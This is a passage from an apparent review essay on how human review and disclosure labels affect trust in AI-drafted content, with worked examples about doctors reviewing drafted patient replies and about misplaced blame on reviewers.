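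Being able to adjust forecasts might also persuade people to use worse ones. In a further experiment, the researchers offered some participants the forecasts of another person with no special expertise. When participants could adjust these forecasts by 5 percentiles, the share who chose them rose from 21 to 41 per cent. The share who chose the model's forecasts rose by a similar amount, from 46 to 69 per cent. A company could therefore make a poor AI system more popular by letting users edit its output.

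Control also seemed to improve people's opinion of the model. In the third study, 30 per cent of those who could adjust its forecasts in the first round chose to use the model alone in the second, compared with 12 per cent of those who could not. However, the people without that control had made no forecasts in the first round, so they had not yet seen how large their own errors could be. This may partly explain why they preferred their own judgement.

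### Are errors memorable, or is control reassuring?

Honeycutt and colleagues suggested in 2020 that people remember errors better after spending time correcting them. In a later paper, they added that correcting a matter of taste, such as which words best identify a topic, may feel more like teaching the system to think as the user does. This would explain why people lost trust in the face detector but not in the text classifier, and why people in other studies liked having control.

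The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In the first 2026 experiment, believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference, while fixing boxes had at least some effect, which fits the idea that effort spent on errors makes them memorable. But the label "computer science" on a history passage is also plainly wrong, and people who corrected such labels did not trust the text classifier significantly less. Correcting a label takes less work than redrawing a box, so effort may matter more than whether the answer is objective.

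People who chose better words did not trust the text classifier more than those who gave no feedback. This is evidence against the idea that adjusting matters of taste gives people a reassuring sense of control. The text experiments therefore show no clear harm from feedback, but no benefit either. They also differed from the face experiments in several ways besides taste. In particular, the text classifier gave reasons for its answers, which Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge could have affected the results.

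The forecasting studies are a stronger challenge to the explanation based on taste. People were much more willing to use a model they could adjust, even though it predicted students' test scores, which are matters of fact. Unlike the people who reviewed photographs, they could not see the right answer while adjusting a forecast, so adjusting it did not draw attention to an obvious error. They could also leave a forecast alone, whereas the photograph reviewers had to fix every error. Obvious errors and compulsory corrections may therefore explain the difference between the studies better than taste does.

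The two lines of research also measure different things, since someone can think less of a system after correcting it and still prefer it to working alone. An experiment could clarify more if it used one task throughout, varied how obvious the errors were and whether people had to correct them, and then asked participants which errors they remembered.

A doctor reviewing drafted replies can easily spot a wrong dose if the visit note is on the screen, and must correct it. This situation is closer to the face experiments, so the doctor may lose some trust in the assistant. That would be unfortunate if the assistant were very accurate and the doctor stopped using it. But many reviewers approve too readily, and a little more suspicion could help them.

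### Whether a human-review label restores trust

People tend to trust work less when they learn that AI helped to produce it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether they did so voluntarily or were required to. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that the experiments had more than 3,000 participants, who saw the use of AI as less legitimate. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that AI labels made content seem less accurate to a representative sample of 3,861 UK adults.

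*Authorship Attribution and Trust in AI-Generated Scientific Texts* (Matveev and Matveeva, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that mentioning a human can reverse the loss of trust caused by an AI label. In the study, 183 Russian-speaking volunteers, most of them probably students, read the same short AI-generated text about superconductors. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.6 without a label, 4.1 with the label "AI-generated" and 5.4 with "AI-generated, human-edited". Willingness to use or share the text followed the same pattern.

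Some of the paper's statistics contradict one another, and its claim that the AI label "halved" trust is wrong, since trust fell from 5.6 to 4.1, or about 27 per cent. The large differences between the averages are still hard to dismiss. All three groups read the same text, so mentioning an editor raised trust by 1.3 points without improving the text.

Other labels had smaller effects. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated their trust in comments with different source labels. The average was 3.69 for "Human", 3.39 for "Human+AI", 3.06 for "AI+Human" and 2.93 for "AI". The difference between the last two could be due to chance. People may therefore give more credit to a human who appears to be the main author than to one who appears to have helped an AI. A label such as "drafted by AI, reviewed by a doctor" might earn less trust than one that puts the doctor first.

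A more detailed disclosure can even reduce trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had people read news articles with no disclosure, one line about the use of AI, or a detailed statement. The detailed statement said that a human had reviewed the article, described what the AI had done and gave an address for reporting errors. The analysis excluded six of the 40 participants because they had overlooked a disclosure.

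For lifestyle articles, average trust was 9.9 out of 15 with no disclosure, 10.2 with a one-line disclosure and 9.2 with a detailed statement. For political articles, there was almost no difference. Participants said they would subscribe to the news outlet after 50 per cent of sessions with no disclosure and 28 per cent of those with detailed statements, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The study cannot isolate the effect of mentioning human review, because the detailed statement also gave readers much more information about the AI. Everyone also read the articles without disclosures first, so tiredness or growing suspicion could have affected the later ratings.

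Even so, 22 of the 34 preferred the detailed version. People can want information that makes them trust a source less, and lower trust may be a sensible response to learning that AI wrote most of an article.

### Patients trust oversight, whether or not it changes the answer

Patients generally say they want a person involved. In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey about documents for clinical research, trust was lowest for AI working without people and highest for people working without AI. A doctor's presence may not remove doubts about AI. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* cites an experiment by Chen and Cui in which 1,762 American adults read descriptions of a physician. When the description mentioned AI assistance, they trusted the physician less and were less willing to seek care.

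*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* compared how different facts on a medical AI tool's label affect its credibility. Mentioning oversight by a health professional raised the odds of a higher credibility rating by 60 per cent. Stating that the tool performed well, instead of poorly, raised them by 45 per cent. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so oversight may not matter more than performance, but patients gave it at least similar weight.

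The best test of whether a label's effect depends on its truth used labels about who had written a message, not who had reviewed it. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 people, nearly all current or former patients of Duke University's health system. Each person received up to three invented exchanges with a clinician, in which either GPT-3.5 or a physician had written the reply. The researchers attributed each reply to AI, to a human or to no one, regardless of who had written it, so many of the labels were false.

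On a five-point scale, patients rated their satisfaction 0.30 points higher for replies written by AI than for those written by humans, but 0.13 points lower for replies with an AI label than for those with a human label. The researchers found no sign that the label's effect depended on whether it was true. Because patients rated satisfaction rather than accuracy, and physicians had already checked the AI's replies, the survey cannot show whether a human label would lead patients to accept a dangerous mistake.

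*Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which labelling AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims shown with them. But people also became more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims shown with labelled ones. They treated a label about an image's origin as evidence about whether the claim was true. Patients could make the same mistake if they took a "reviewed by a doctor" notice to mean that the reply was correct.

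Researchers could test this by showing patients correct and incorrect replies, with and without the notice, and recording which ones they question. If the notice led patients to accept more correct replies but no more incorrect ones, the added trust would be useful. If they accepted more of both, the notice's usefulness would depend on how many incorrect replies the doctor caught.

### False assurance and misplaced blame

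Review is nominal when a person signs off on outputs without enough time, information or authority to judge them. Critics object that nominal review reassures other people but leaves most of the errors in place. This can do harm if those people then check less carefully, as developers may after an automated review finds no problems.

Suppose 10,000 drafted replies contain 100 wrong doses. If the hospital sends them without review and tells patients so, patients and pharmacists notice 30 of the errors and 70 get through. If doctors review the replies but catch only 15 errors, 85 remain. If patients who read "reviewed by a doctor" then check less carefully, and they and their pharmacists notice only a tenth of the remaining errors, about 77 get through, more than with no review. With these figures, doctors would have to catch more than 22 per cent of the errors for fewer to get through than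 with no review. If they caught 70 per cent, only 27 would get through.

Reviewers and their colleagues may also become less careful. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a tool for reviewing scientific literature that makes users stop at mandatory checkpoints. After a short session, 22 of its 63 users still rated their trust in unchecked AI summaries at 4 or 5, the top of the scale. This shows that mandatory checkpoints do not by themselves make people cautious, though it does not prove that these users would skip the checks.

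The second part of the objection, which Passi and Singh raise, is that reviewers may be blamed unfairly. An approval leaves a record with one person's name on it, and after an accident that person is the easiest to hold responsible. If a developer approves a dangerous command that 86 per cent of Anthropic's testers also approved, punishing the developer will do little to stop the next dangerous command.

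Misplaced blame can also weaken the incentive to fix the system. Suppose an AI tool makes 100 errors a year that cost $2,000 each, and a $50,000 model correction would prevent half of them. The correction would save $100,000, twice what it costs. But if the company that runs the tool can pass 85 per cent of the losses on to its reviewers and their insurers, the company would save only $15,000. Keeping the faulty tool, and the reviewers who take the blame for it, would then be cheaper for the company than correcting the model.

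### What an accountable person can still do

Defenders of human review can reply that it also helps people after an error has occurred. Someone who has received a wrong dose or lost a loan needs a person who can listen to new facts, explain the decision and reverse it. Review can therefore be valuable even if it catches very few errors beforehand. For example, a patient who knows that her doctor cut her dose to 5 mg can get the record corrected only if someone with access to it answers her.

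A weak reviewer may also reveal a repeated fault. If the same fault causes 20 wrong doses and a doctor has an independent 15 per cent chance of noticing each one, the doctor has a 96 per cent chance of noticing at least one. Most of the 20 patients would still receive the wrong dose. But if the doctor reports the error and engineers fix its cause, the review protects later patients far better than catching 15 per cent of errors would. A doctor who has to answer for the model's replies has a good reason to report the error.

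Some readers in the study by Prajod and colleagues seemed to value this kind of accountability. They saw the address for reporting errors as a step towards it and missed the assurance of human approval when a disclosure left it out. However, two participants suspected that outlets might use disclosures to "whitewash" their use of AI, as an outlet would be doing if it listed an address that nobody monitored.

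This reply works only if the accountable person has the power to change something. A doctor with 30 seconds for each draft can reasonably be held responsible for a careless edit, but not for a prompt that leaves out the visit note. The manager who chose the tool, set the review threshold and decided how many doctors to employ should be responsible for that. The tool's supplier should also keep its share of responsibility, as Utah requires of Nolla Health.

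A hospital could separate these roles in its notice to patients. The notice might state that AI drafts the replies, that a doctor reads each one, and that doctors stopped 14 of 20 wrong doses in the latest test. It could also name the person responsible for the service and give a number to call if a dose looks wrong. Patients might trust this notice less than a simple "reviewed by a doctor", but they would have a better idea of when to check the dose themselves.
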